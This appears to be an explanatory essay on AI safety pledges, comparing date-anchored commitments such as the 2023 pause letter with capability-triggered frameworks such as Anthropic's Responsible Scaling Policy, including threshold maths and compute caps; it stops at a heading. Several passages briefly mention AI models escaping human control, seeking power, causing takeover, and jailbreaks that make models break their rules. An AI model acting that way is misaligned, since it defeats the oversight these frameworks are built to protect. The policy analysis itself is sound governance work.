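# Date-anchored and trigger-anchored commitments in AI safety pledges

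## What separates a pledge tied to a date from one tied to a trigger?

An AI safety pledge is a public promise, usually voluntary, by a company or a government about how it will test, secure, train or release powerful AI systems. There are two basic ways to set when a pledge takes effect. A date-anchored commitment falls due on a stated date, whatever has happened by then. For example, a company might promise to publish a safety report by February. A trigger-anchored commitment falls due when somebody observes a stated condition, such as when a company promises stronger safeguards once one of its models can do some dangerous thing.

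The best-known attempt at a dated commitment in AI is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risk. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed.

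The letter requested a pause, but none happened. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Reed Albergotti in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it safe to discuss slowing down. When the six months ended on 22 September 2023, the institute could point to congressional hearings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter, noted in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that no new laws had passed.

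The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) concedes that the governance measures the institute wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the six-month pause was not an estimate of how long the work would take. The institute defended the length on the grounds that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. A lab that had paused for the minimum period could have resumed in late September with the protocols still unwritten.

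Three days before that period ended, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic (2023) committed, with no date attached, to pause the scaling of its models or delay their release whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. The rule is clearest in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), where a "Capability Threshold" determines when protections must rise and "Required Safeguards" set the standard they must meet. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic must apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained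 model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, called such promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place or delay release or further development.

### The parts of a commitment

Both kinds of commitment have five parts. The table lists them for the pause letter and the 2025 version of the RSP.

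| Part | Pause letter, March 2023 | RSP, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it due | The calendar: at once, for at least six months | A model reaches a capability threshold, or Anthropic cannot show that it is far enough below |
| What must be done | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Apply the ASL-3 safeguards that match the threshold |
| Who judges | Nobody named | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff |
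| Who can amend it | Nobody named | The board, on a proposal from those two people and in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| What follows a breach | Governments should step in with a moratorium | Anthropic investigates, takes corrective action and keeps its board informed |

Most of the contrasts in the table have nothing to do with dates or triggers. Anthropic could have promised ASL-3 safeguards for all its models by 1 June 2025 without changing the other four rows. The Future of Life Institute later moved from a date to a trigger. The pause it called for in 2023 could end after a set time, but its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in.

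The two forms differ only in the first part, but that part determines who knows when the promise is due. When a date arrives, the company, its regulator and journalists all know at the same time. When a model crosses a threshold, the first to know is whoever tested it, normally the developer. Under the 2025 RSP, Anthropic's staff write a report on the model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The public receives a summary when the model is released. Anthropic treats its list of specific weapons-related capabilities as sensitive and plans to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. An outsider who suspects that the company is late must therefore first establish that the duty has begun, which makes the choice of who judges this far more important than it is with a fixed date.

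However, a date settles only when a duty begins. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has stopped a training run, and the letter contained no method for verifying a halt. The letter also still required measuring capability, since someone would have had to decide which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4". In the FAQs, the institute proposed using total training computation as a proxy.

### Notation and mixed forms

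Write T for the calendar time at which a date-anchored duty starts. For a trigger-anchored duty, let c(t) be the capability of a developer's strongest model at time t, and c* the threshold. The duty should start at τ, the first time at which capability reaches the threshold:

τ = min { t : c(t) ≥ c* }

Nobody observes c(t) directly. The developer runs tests at particular times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and each test yields a measured result m(tᵢ). In practice the duty starts at the first test after τ whose result reaches the threshold:

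τₘ = min { tᵢ ≥ τ : m(tᵢ) ≥ c* }

The delay between τ and τₘ can come from the time between tests or from poor elicitation, meaning that testers fail to draw out the model's full ability. Suppose a developer tests every six months and its model crosses the threshold in month 7. If the test in month 12 is accurate, the duty starts five months late. If the testers don't draw out the model's full ability until month 18, the duty starts eleven months late. More frequent testing shortens only the delay caused by the time between tests.

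The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a test result reaches c* before the model's real capability does. A developer may accept some false alarms on purpose. Under the 2025 RSP, Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed a threshold whenever it cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below it, so the duty can begin before τ. This rule is cautious, but making that case still requires judgement. In a February 2026 entry in its policy update log, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like.

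Dates and triggers can also be combined, and four combinations matter. The examples are invented.

- **The earlier of the two, min(T, τ).** A company promises an outside security audit by 1 January, or as soon as a model crosses the threshold if that happens sooner.
- **The later of the two, max(T, τ).** The company promises the audit once a model crosses the threshold, but in no case before 1 January, so that the auditors have time to prepare.
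- **A trigger with a backstop date B.** The audit starts when the trigger fires, or on B if it has not fired by then. The arithmetic is that of the earlier-of form. The difference lies in the purpose: the parties expect the trigger to do the work and set B late, as insurance against tests that never register a crossing. They may also attach a lighter duty to B than to the trigger.
- **A waiting period of length w.** The company may not release a model until w days after a test shows that it has crossed the threshold, which makes τₘ + w the first permitted release date.

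In all four, τₘ replaces τ once real tests are involved. If the pledge uses the earlier of the two times, min(T, τₘ), the duty begins by T even if every test misses the crossing. If it uses the later, max(T, τₘ), a missed crossing can postpone the duty indefinitely, and the duty cannot begin before T even if the tests catch the crossing at once.

Like a waiting period, a deadline can run from a trigger, but it requires a company to act before the time is up instead of forbidding it to act until then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks significantly greater than those of any model it has already analysed in public. The 30 days are fixed, but they start only when Anthropic itself makes that determination.

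### Slippage, gaming and quiet redefinition

Slippage means delivering late, or pushing the due date or threshold further out. Gaming means influencing what is measured to technically meet a promise or avoid its terms. Quiet redefinition means changing what the promise means, with little notice, so that past or planned conduct complies. All three can happen to both date-anchored and trigger-anchored pledges, as these invented cases show.

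| Failure | Date-anchored pledge | Trigger-anchored pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Slippage | A lab promises a safety report by 1 March and publishes it on 20 May. | A lab raises its threshold from "helps a novice" to "helps a trained chemist" just before testing a new model. |
| Gaming | A lab publishes two pages on 1 March and labels them the report. | A lab tests its model with poor prompts, and the score stays under the line. |
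| Quiet redefinition | A lab that promised to stop training until September edits its web page so that "training" covers only runs larger than any it has planned. | A lab edits its definition of "deployment" to leave out use by its own staff, who are already using the model. |

Real conduct is harder to classify. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of capability tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended. It also lengthened the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The three-day delay was plain slippage, but trivial. The longer interval was also slippage because it moved the due date later, though there may well be a good reason to give testers more time. Anthropic announced and logged the change, so it was not quiet redefinition.

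In the same disclosure, Anthropic reported that some of the tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely, and nothing in the disclosure suggests the omission was deliberate. But weak elicitation lowers m(t) whatever the motive, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell a careless test from a gamed one. Checking whether a deadline was missed doesn't require making that distinction.

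Notice distinguishes an open amendment from a quiet redefinition. Under the 2025 RSP, Anthropic had to publish a new version before any change took effect and record the differences in a change log, so a silent edit would itself have been a breach. Anthropic could still weaken a promise publicly. The 2025 text even included an escape clause saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and thereby posed a serious risk to the world.

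### Promises about process and promises about substance

Some pledges concern process, such as publishing, testing or reporting, while others concern substance, such as not training a certain model or not deploying it without certain protections. Anthropic drew this distinction in the first RSP, noting that meeting the higher safety levels was more than a procedural matter and might take research breakthroughs. A company that promises to conduct red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is making a pledge about process. If it also promises to withhold the model unless the red team fails to get dangerous help from it, that pledge is about substance, and the company cannot be sure in advance that it can keep the promise and still release the model.

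Pledges tied to a date mostly commit a company to procedures, while limits on what it builds or releases are mostly tied to triggers. In the 2026 RSP, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months and, roughly once a year, an outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its promises to hold back apply only under certain conditions. For example, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has built, or will imminently build, a model capable enough to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy also provides for a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security and other substantive matters over the coming months and years, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company describes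 these as "no hard commitments".

A company can safely name a day for publishing a report because it controls when it publishes. Pledges to halt work use triggers instead because the company does not know when a model will become dangerous, and a fixed date could arrive years too early or too late.

This makes the track records of the two forms hard to compare. If companies turn out to keep more of their dated promises, that may be because publishing a report is much easier than halting a training run. The pause letter is a rare case of a date attached to a difficult, substantive action, but the labs never agreed to it, so its failure is poor evidence about how well they keep dates. A fairer test would compare promises that require similar kinds of action. For example, the 2025 RSP included a triggered promise about process, to notify the US government if a model needed more than the baseline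 ASL-2 protections, which is best compared with a promise to deliver a report on a fixed day.

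## Why were AI safety frameworks built on capability triggers?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of a capability-triggered safety policy in early 2023, with help from Karnofsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A week after Anthropic published the first such policy, METR recommended in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that other developers state in theirs which observations about dangerous capabilities would show that it was unsafe to keep scaling, and which protections they needed to contain the risk.

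Karnofsky made the fullest public case for the idea in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in September and December 2024. He has a personal interest in the question because he is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025 to work on its RSP.

### The case for triggers

Karnofsky (2024) argues in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that developers should apply quick, easy remedies as soon as a risk looks plausible, and use triggers only for safeguards that are very burdensome or take years to prepare. In 2024 nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests without also making it refuse nearly everything else, and Karnofsky thought the best models of the time were probably not dangerous enough to justify such measures. He wrote in the Carnegie Endowment primer that triggers would let companies and governments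 prepare "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology".

A trigger also lets people who disagree about timing agree on a response. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in forty years, if ever, can support the same conditional promise, even though they will not support the same pause. Karnofsky predicted that the first person would expect strong safeguards soon and the second would expect little more than some testing. Painter, METR's policy director, made the same point in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). Sceptics shouldn't be upset, he said, because "if they are correct, then there are no interventions required". Karnofsky had hoped since 2023 for "a much broader consensus around conditional pausing" than around an immediate pause, and commenters brought that passage up again in the LessWrong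 discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

The bargain offers sceptics less than Painter suggests. Even if they are right about the danger, developers must still run the tests, and must add safeguards whenever they cannot rule the capability out. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

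Triggers also move the deadline for safeguards when progress is faster or slower than forecast. Suppose in 2024 a company expects dangerous models in 2028 and promises safeguards by 1 January of that year. If one of its models crosses the threshold in mid-2026, that model goes unprotected for eighteen months. If the first dangerous model arrives in 2032, the company has paid for four years of safeguards it did not need. Under a trigger, the safeguards are due in 2026 or 2032, provided the tests catch the crossing. The company still has to forecast so it can plan, and Karnofsky imagines its staff predicting the dangerous capability "in N years" and hiring to match. A bad forecast can leave the company without safeguards and obliged to wait until they are ready, but its commitment stays the same.

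Karnofsky and Painter expected this obligation to change how companies spent money. According to Painter, AI company leaders tend to see the teams that improve their models as the source of their products, and security and safety as a nice extra. Once they have promised to halt without safeguards, they can see that safety work might become "the rate-limiting step" on building better models. Anthropic reported that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Karnofsky credits the RSP with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) related to chemical and biological weapons. Those defences needed work from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts that the company would have built them without something like the RSP. He is unsure whether they were worth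 the effort. This evidence comes from people who designed or ran the policies, and no outsider can observe what Anthropic would have spent otherwise, but it is specific enough to take seriously.

Neither METR nor Karnofsky thought voluntary promises would be enough. METR wanted to use them as a testbed for rules that would require companies to test models for dangerous capabilities and restrict the models when nothing else could contain the risk. In September 2024 Karnofsky sketched a timetable of one or two years of voluntary policies, followed by industry standards and outside audits, with regulation perhaps two years away. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also thought triggers were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, where it may be better to monitor for problems and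 respond to them.

### How the first framework worked

Anthropic's RSP of September 2023 is the earliest full example of a framework built on capability triggers. It begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic's first concern was that a model might help people outside government make biological weapons. The company compared this danger with what those people could already do using a search engine and textbooks.

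Anthropic set the ASL-3 capability threshold at a model that would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm by spreading dangerous abilities, lowering the cost of an attack or making new kinds of attack possible.

Nobody can test for this directly, because a full test would mean making the weapon. Developers therefore use early-warning tests, which set tasks easier than the dangerous one. A model that fails them is probably well short of the dangerous capability. For its Claude 3 models in 2024, Anthropic used multiple-choice questions on biology and a trial that compared people using Claude 3 with people using only internet search. According to results quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, people using the model without its safeguards answered slightly more accurately and took less time. Anthropic judged this a minor gain, below the threshold it had set for the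 tests. It had deliberately set that threshold low, and if a model crossed it, experts would review whether the risk was real or the threshold too cautious.

The next two parts, a safety margin and a test interval, work together. Anthropic measured both in effective compute, which counts the computing power used in training and also improvements in algorithms. Let C* be the effective compute at which a model would reach the dangerous capability. Anthropic aimed for tests that a model would trip at one sixth of that amount, C*/6, and it tested again after every fourfold rise. In the worst case, a model is just below C*/6 at one test and passes unnoticed. The next test comes at four times that level:

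4 × C*/6 = ⅔ C*

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the tests are set to trip at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and it trips the next test after a fourfold rise, at 396 units, about a third below the danger point. Its effective compute could still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it became dangerous. Anthropic wanted this slack so that training could safely continue while the testers worked. If tests came only at every eightfold rise, the second test would come at 792 units, past the danger point. In general, a safety margin of b and a testing interval of k leave a factor of b/k, so the interval must be smaller than the margin.

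Anthropic's policy, the first trigger-anchored framework, tied the interval between tests to compute, so tests came closer together when the company scaled up quickly. The policy also required testing every three months, a deadline Anthropic later missed by three days.

ASL-3 required Anthropic to make it unlikely that criminals or other non-state attackers could steal a model's weights, and very expensive for a state to do so. Anthropic also had to build strong defences against misuse, including a maximum time for responding to new jailbreaks. If these safeguards were not ready when a model reached the threshold in the tests, the duty to delay applied.

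METR's original proposal allowed an exception to this duty. A developer could keep scaling if other companies' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried every other way to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic defined ASL-3 but left the higher levels for later, promising to specify the ASL-4 safeguards before its models reached ASL-3. It admitted that this meant "building the airplane while flying it". The higher levels described systems that nobody had yet built, unlike the biosafety levels that inspired the scheme, which cover existing pathogens.

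### The OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The table compares these original designs, using the Carnegie Endowment primer's quotations and descriptions.

| Part | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "Low", "medium", "high" and "critical" levels in four categories of risk | "Critical Capability Levels", such as significantly helping a non-expert to develop a known biological threat |
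| Early warning | Tests throughout training, including after any rise of more than twofold in effective compute | Tests designed to leave "an adequate safety buffer" |
| Safeguards | Stronger security for model weights once a model reaches "high", or OpenAI forecasts that it will | A range of security and deployment measures, which the company picks from case by case |
| If safeguards are missing | No deployment above "medium" and no further development above "high", both scored after safeguards | Pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests |

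OpenAI scored each model twice, before and after applying safeguards. It could release a model that first scored "high" on biological weapons if blocking dangerous answers or restricting access to trusted users lowered the score to "medium". Raw capability determined when security had to improve, but the decision to release also depended on how well the safeguards worked.

Google DeepMind's duty to delay was the loosest of the three. The company did not say which safeguards went with which capability level, although it intended to in a later version. If a model reached a test's threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company could respond with a more precise test instead of a pause. That might be sensible if the first test was crude, but it also made a pause easy to avoid.

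All three companies have since rewritten these documents, and Anthropic's 2026 version replaced the general duty to pause with narrower, conditional promises.

### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

By late 2024 Karnofsky thought the companies' thresholds left too much room for interpretation. OpenAI's text, for example, referred to a model that gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, a phrase that could describe a slightly better search engine or a patient expert tutor. He proposed six thresholds that were more specific, which he called tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the other two concern political and commercial persuasion and the automation of AI research.

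He chose the capabilities by five criteria. Each needed a plausible route to serious harm, and the safeguards had to be hard to put in place. The potential damage had to be very large, meaning a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description of each capability had to be specific enough to guide the design of tests, and the capability had to be one that might arrive fairly soon.

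The tripwire for basic chemical and biological weapons shows how a capability can create the need for a safeguard. A model crosses it if it can advise people as well as a human expert, giving someone with a college education but no relevant expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky's illustrative figures are a budget of $50,000, six months of work and a chance of success above 10 per cent. Only a small share of people now have the expertise, and few of them want to use it this way. A model with this capability would supply the expertise to anyone with access to the model. Karnofsky puts the possible damage in the trillions of dollars, based on a comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic.

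Such a person could get the advice by tricking the public version of the model, or by obtaining its weights and removing its training to refuse. The developer must therefore ensure that determined users reliably fail to get the advice and that a terrorist group is highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it. These requirements would also rule out publishing the weights, since anyone could then remove the protections, although Karnofsky leaves open whether that loss would be justified.

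He pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run within about a year. For this tripwire, researchers would ask amateurs to carry out laboratory tasks as difficult as making a weapon but with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between humans. Only some of the amateurs would have the model's help. If that help enabled them to succeed, the developer should act as though the capability were present, because no harder test would be available.

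A limit eval is slow and expensive, but it helps in designing cheaper tests. For example, one stage of the work might require diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph. A model that cannot do this probably cannot guide an amateur through the whole process, so failing the cheaper test is good evidence that it would fail the limit eval, though passing is much weaker evidence that it would succeed. Researchers can find out which steps matter most by having a human expert advise amateurs over a chat service, and can then turn the transcripts into automated questions.

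The tripwire for AI research is harder to turn into a set of safeguards. A model crosses it if it can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar cost, or if it makes AI progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. Karnofsky estimated that the leading teams had a few hundred researchers each, and that such a model could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. Painter adds that once AI systems can improve themselves, developers will struggle to show that their models lack any other dangerous capability. Karnofsky suggests some preparations that a company can work on itself, namely security against well-resourced state spies and a plan for detecting models that seek power. He also suggests preventing a violent race through international coordination, which no company can provide alone.

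### Did conditional promises displace direct limits?

Many people who worried about AI accepted the RSP as a compromise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes their understanding that a company could carry on for now because it had agreed to stop if it could not meet its conditions. When Anthropic withdrew the general duty to pause in February 2026, some of these people asked whether the compromise had been a mistake from the start.

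Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this case in the discussion of Karnofsky's post there. Around 2023, he wrote, advocates of AI safety had to choose what to ask of governments. They could say that progress was already too fast and call for immediate limits, for example on the computing power used to train models, or they could ask only for agreement to slow down later if tests revealed a danger. Habryka estimated that about 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding moved to the conditional plan, much of it into organisations that design the tests. He thought the plan produced neither tests clear enough to serve as legal triggers nor promises that companies would keep. He wanted that effort to go into direct measures such as liability for harms caused by AI, taxes on chips and moratoriums on building data centres. He did not defend the six-month pause, which he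 thought would have been little use by itself.

Karnofsky replied that political will to slow AI in any form was far weaker than he had hoped, and that this was an even stronger argument against campaigns for an immediate pause. He had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. Governments had used computing thresholds to decide which companies must report to them, not to set such limits. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point the original RSP implied, because it would have kept researchers from studying more capable models while preventing almost no catastrophic risk.

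They also disagreed about how much effort the conditional plan had taken. Karnofsky pointed out that work on testing began before if-then commitments and had other uses. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said that only two or three of its current staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another commenter disputed that figure, saying that many others had long been part of the field. Habryka withdrew his claim that most of Anthropic's safety work had revolved around the RSP, and estimated the RSP's share at 15 to 20 per cent of the company's work.

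The conditional approach spread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks, some of which resulted from a pledge at the 2024 Seoul summit. Nine of the frameworks had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. The approach also reached the law through California's SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's Code of Practice, which asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk. But in both cases the developer chooses the thresholds, which is far from the binding regulation that METR and Karnofsky had in mind.

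Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher and early defender of the RSP, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy and that "evaluation-gated scaling" was a concrete alternative. In the 2026 discussion, he wrote that his case had always depended heavily on company policies turning into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. He said people should give the argument less weight.

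Hubinger's change of mind supports Habryka's view that the conditional plan failed politically, but it does not show that direct limits would have done better. Weak support for direct limits is poor evidence against them if few people were campaigning for them. Even so, Karnofsky's argument about pauses is stronger, since no government imposed one despite the enormous publicity the 2023 letter attracted. The question is more open for the measures Habryka actually favours. His examples of political momentum include proposals in Congress to halt the construction of data centres and the liability provisions of California's SB 1047, a bill that passed the legislature in 2024 before the governor vetoed it.

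## How early must a trigger fire, and when is a date safer?

A capability trigger is useful only if it fires early enough to get safeguards working before the danger arrives. The first frameworks tried to ensure this with early-warning tests. By late 2026, some critics thought AI companies should stop waiting for test results and slow down from a fixed date. US officials had already made a similar choice for encryption, setting deadlines for replacing vulnerable systems before anyone was known to have a quantum computer that could break them.

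### The case for starting at a fixed time

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Westover (2026) criticises a plan that is popular in the AI industry. Before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors found this argument, known as a safety case, unconvincing, the company would halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. The halt is trigger-anchored because it falls due when the auditors reject the safety case.

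Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes slower than expected. AI developers are in a worse position, because nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

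A rule about deployment also doesn't stop thieves from stealing a company's algorithms, if its security is weak, and building a dangerous model themselves, even if the company never deploys one. Other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows it is serious by making a sacrifice. And because the later pause has no set date, it might take people by surprise and leave too little time for international agreement.

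These objections apply more strongly to safety cases than to triggers in general, since a trigger can be set to fire well before the danger point. Westover accepts that risk assessment matters but objects to relying on it before the science is mature. Others in the group had gone further in August, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, described a legal limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, as their best guess at the ideal system. They would introduce it last because it needed the most preparation.

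First, the group wants a limit that applies whatever the tests show. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this "unconditional pacing" and gives the example of a constant cap on the computing power a company may use for AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a version with a start date. From January 2027, about six weeks after they published the proposal, companies would use no more than 15 per cent of their compute for capabilities research. Capabilities research here covers training stronger models, experiments to improve algorithms and data, and any use of AI models to help with that work.

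Companies could still use the rest of their compute for other work. In an invented example with a slightly looser limit, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15 per cent cap would add one year before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail, so the one-year figure is best treated as a guess at the scale of the effect.

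Lifland explains why the cap applies to research and not just to large training runs. If a company delays a training run but keeps improving its algorithms, the improvements pile up, and capability may jump as soon as the run goes ahead.

To show compliance with the cap, each company would still have to log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, and publish the shares for an auditor to check. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition of capabilities work. Their website setting out the full plan (Dean and Larsen 2026) lists ways to cheat, such as mislabelling capabilities research or moving it to outside computers. They think the basic method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, though extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. The cap therefore shifts disputes from what a model can do to how a company uses its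 computers.

### How far below the danger level a trigger must sit

If capability grows at a steady rate, the braking distance in Westover's analogy is easy to calculate. In this calculation, a model becomes dangerous at capability level c*, and measured capability doubles every d months. Safeguards take L months to put in place once work begins, and the developer tests its models every Δ months.

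In the worst case, a model crosses the trigger just after a test. The developer finds out Δ months later and then needs L months for the safeguards. During those L + Δ months, capability multiplies by 2^((L+Δ)/d). The safeguards will be ready in time only if capability is still no higher than c* at the end, so the highest safe position for the trigger is:

trigger = c* × 2^(−(L+Δ)/d)

Suppose safeguards take 12 months and the company tests every 6 months, so it needs 18 months in all. If capability doubles every 7 months, it grows about sixfold in that time, so the trigger must be set at about 1/6 of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every 4 months, it grows about 23-fold, and the trigger must be set at about 1/23 of that level.

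Both doubling times come from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is likely to complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR (2026) estimated in January that the leading models' horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which it rounds to seven months. The doubling time was 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

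The table applies the formula to these rates, with results rounded to whole months. The last column assumes that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. That number is invented, since nobody has established the time horizon at which models become dangerous.

| Doubling time | Basis | Trigger as a share of c* | Trigger if c* is 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
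| 7 months | METR, 2019–2025 | 1/6 | 27 hours |
| 4 months | METR, since 2023 | 1/23 | 7 hours |
| 3 months | METR, since 2024 | 1/64 | 2.5 hours |
| 2 months | Invented: twice the pace since 2023 | 1/512 | 19 minutes |

Modest changes in the growth rate or the lead time move the trigger a long way because both d and the lead time are in the exponent. If a safeguard takes three years, as strong security might, and capability doubles every four months, the trigger must be set at roughly 1/1,450 of the dangerous level. In the 160-hour example, this is just under seven minutes, close to what METR measured for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Few people would have accepted a seven-minute horizon as the trigger for a three-year security programme.

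The formula also assumes that the company keeps improving its models while it builds the safeguards. If the company will really stop at c*, late safeguards cost it money but don't create danger, so the trigger only has to allow for the gap between tests. It can then be set at about a third of c* with a four-month doubling time, or just over half with a seven-month one. Anthropic's first RSP relied on this, combining a sixfold safety margin for testing with a duty to pause if safeguards were missing. A company that weakens its promise to pause needs an earlier trigger to get the same protection.

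#### If growth is not steady

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides some evidence for steady growth, since an exponential curve fits the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that bends more sharply upwards. But a company that sets a trigger this way is betting that the rate will hold for the next 18 months.

In November 2026 that looked doubtful. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and threefold. METR based the 1.9-fold estimate on an index of benchmark scores rather than on time horizons, but suppose doubling times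 shrank in the same proportion.

Suppose a company expected a four-month doubling time and put its trigger at 1/23 of c*. If progress is twice as fast as expected, its models reach c* nine months after crossing the trigger. In the worst case, the company detects the crossing in month 6 and has its safeguards ready in month 18, nine months too late. If progress is three times as fast as expected, the models reach c* in month 6, on the day the test detects the crossing.

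Measurement errors can also delay a trigger. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, an error that large could make a trigger fire nearly five months too late, unless the same error affected the estimate of c*.

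Even a careful developer may not know whether a model has crossed a trigger. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. The seven-hour trigger in the 160-hour example falls well inside that interval. Treating an uncertain result as a crossing, as Anthropic did under its 2025 RSP, is safer, but the developer then takes on the burden of the commitment sooner.

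Some critics think that time horizons exaggerate the danger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If the danger depends on what AI can do in real work, a trigger written in benchmark hours could fire about five doublings early, which is 20 months if horizons double every four months. That is a lot to ask of sceptics, whose support was one of the main reasons for using triggers.

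### Why encryption got dates

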